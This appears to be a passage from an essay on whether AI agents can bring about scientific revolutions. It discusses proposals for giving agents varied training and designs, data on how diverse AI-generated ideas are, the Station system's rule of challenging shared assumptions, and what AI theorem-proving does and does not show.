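Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, propose dividing the two sides of the essential tension among AI agents, much as Kuhn's footnote divided them among members of a profession. Some agents would follow the evidence cautiously, while others would pursue unlikely ideas.

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that existing systems do not achieve this. Many language models are "mixtures of experts", which send each word to a few of their many sub-networks. But developers train all the sub-networks together for a single goal, so the sub-networks tend to share the same blind spots. Asking one model to play devil's advocate has a similar weakness, because the critic has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it criticises. Singer and Garzino Demo want agents with different training data and different designs, working in partly separate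 groups so that a cautious manager cannot stop a risky idea too early.

Their case relies partly on models such as Zollman's and on the history of stomach ulcers, which Radomski and colleagues have called into question. Tang and Yang's data provide a more direct test. The average distance between ideas from different language models was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap between the agents' overall figure and the human one, so mixing models helps somewhat. All five systems were language models, and a mixture of more fundamentally different systems might do better.

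*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also recommends deliberate variety, arguing that a model that perfectly reproduced the scientific literature might never produce a revolution. When systems disagree, it recommends identifying the assumptions they differ on and choosing an experiment to decide between them, instead of averaging their answers.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a system whose agents must from time to time list up to three assumptions that everyone relies on without question, then try to challenge at least one by experiment. But under their instructions, agents should choose technical assumptions "within existing method classes" rather than broad ones, so even this planned dissent mostly leaves the framework unchallenged.

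### The evidence from mathematics

AI systems have proved difficult mathematical theorems despite their narrow range of ideas. Mathematics was also the only field in which Tang and Yang found no narrowing.

When mathematicians give an AI system a theorem to prove, they have already posed the problem and agreed on what would count as a solution. Such problems are close to Kuhn's puzzles, except that nobody can guarantee a solution is within reach. Solving them shows how much AI can achieve inside a framework that people have built. Better evidence that AI can change the framework would be a question or concept from an AI system that mathematicians then adopted as the basis of their own research.
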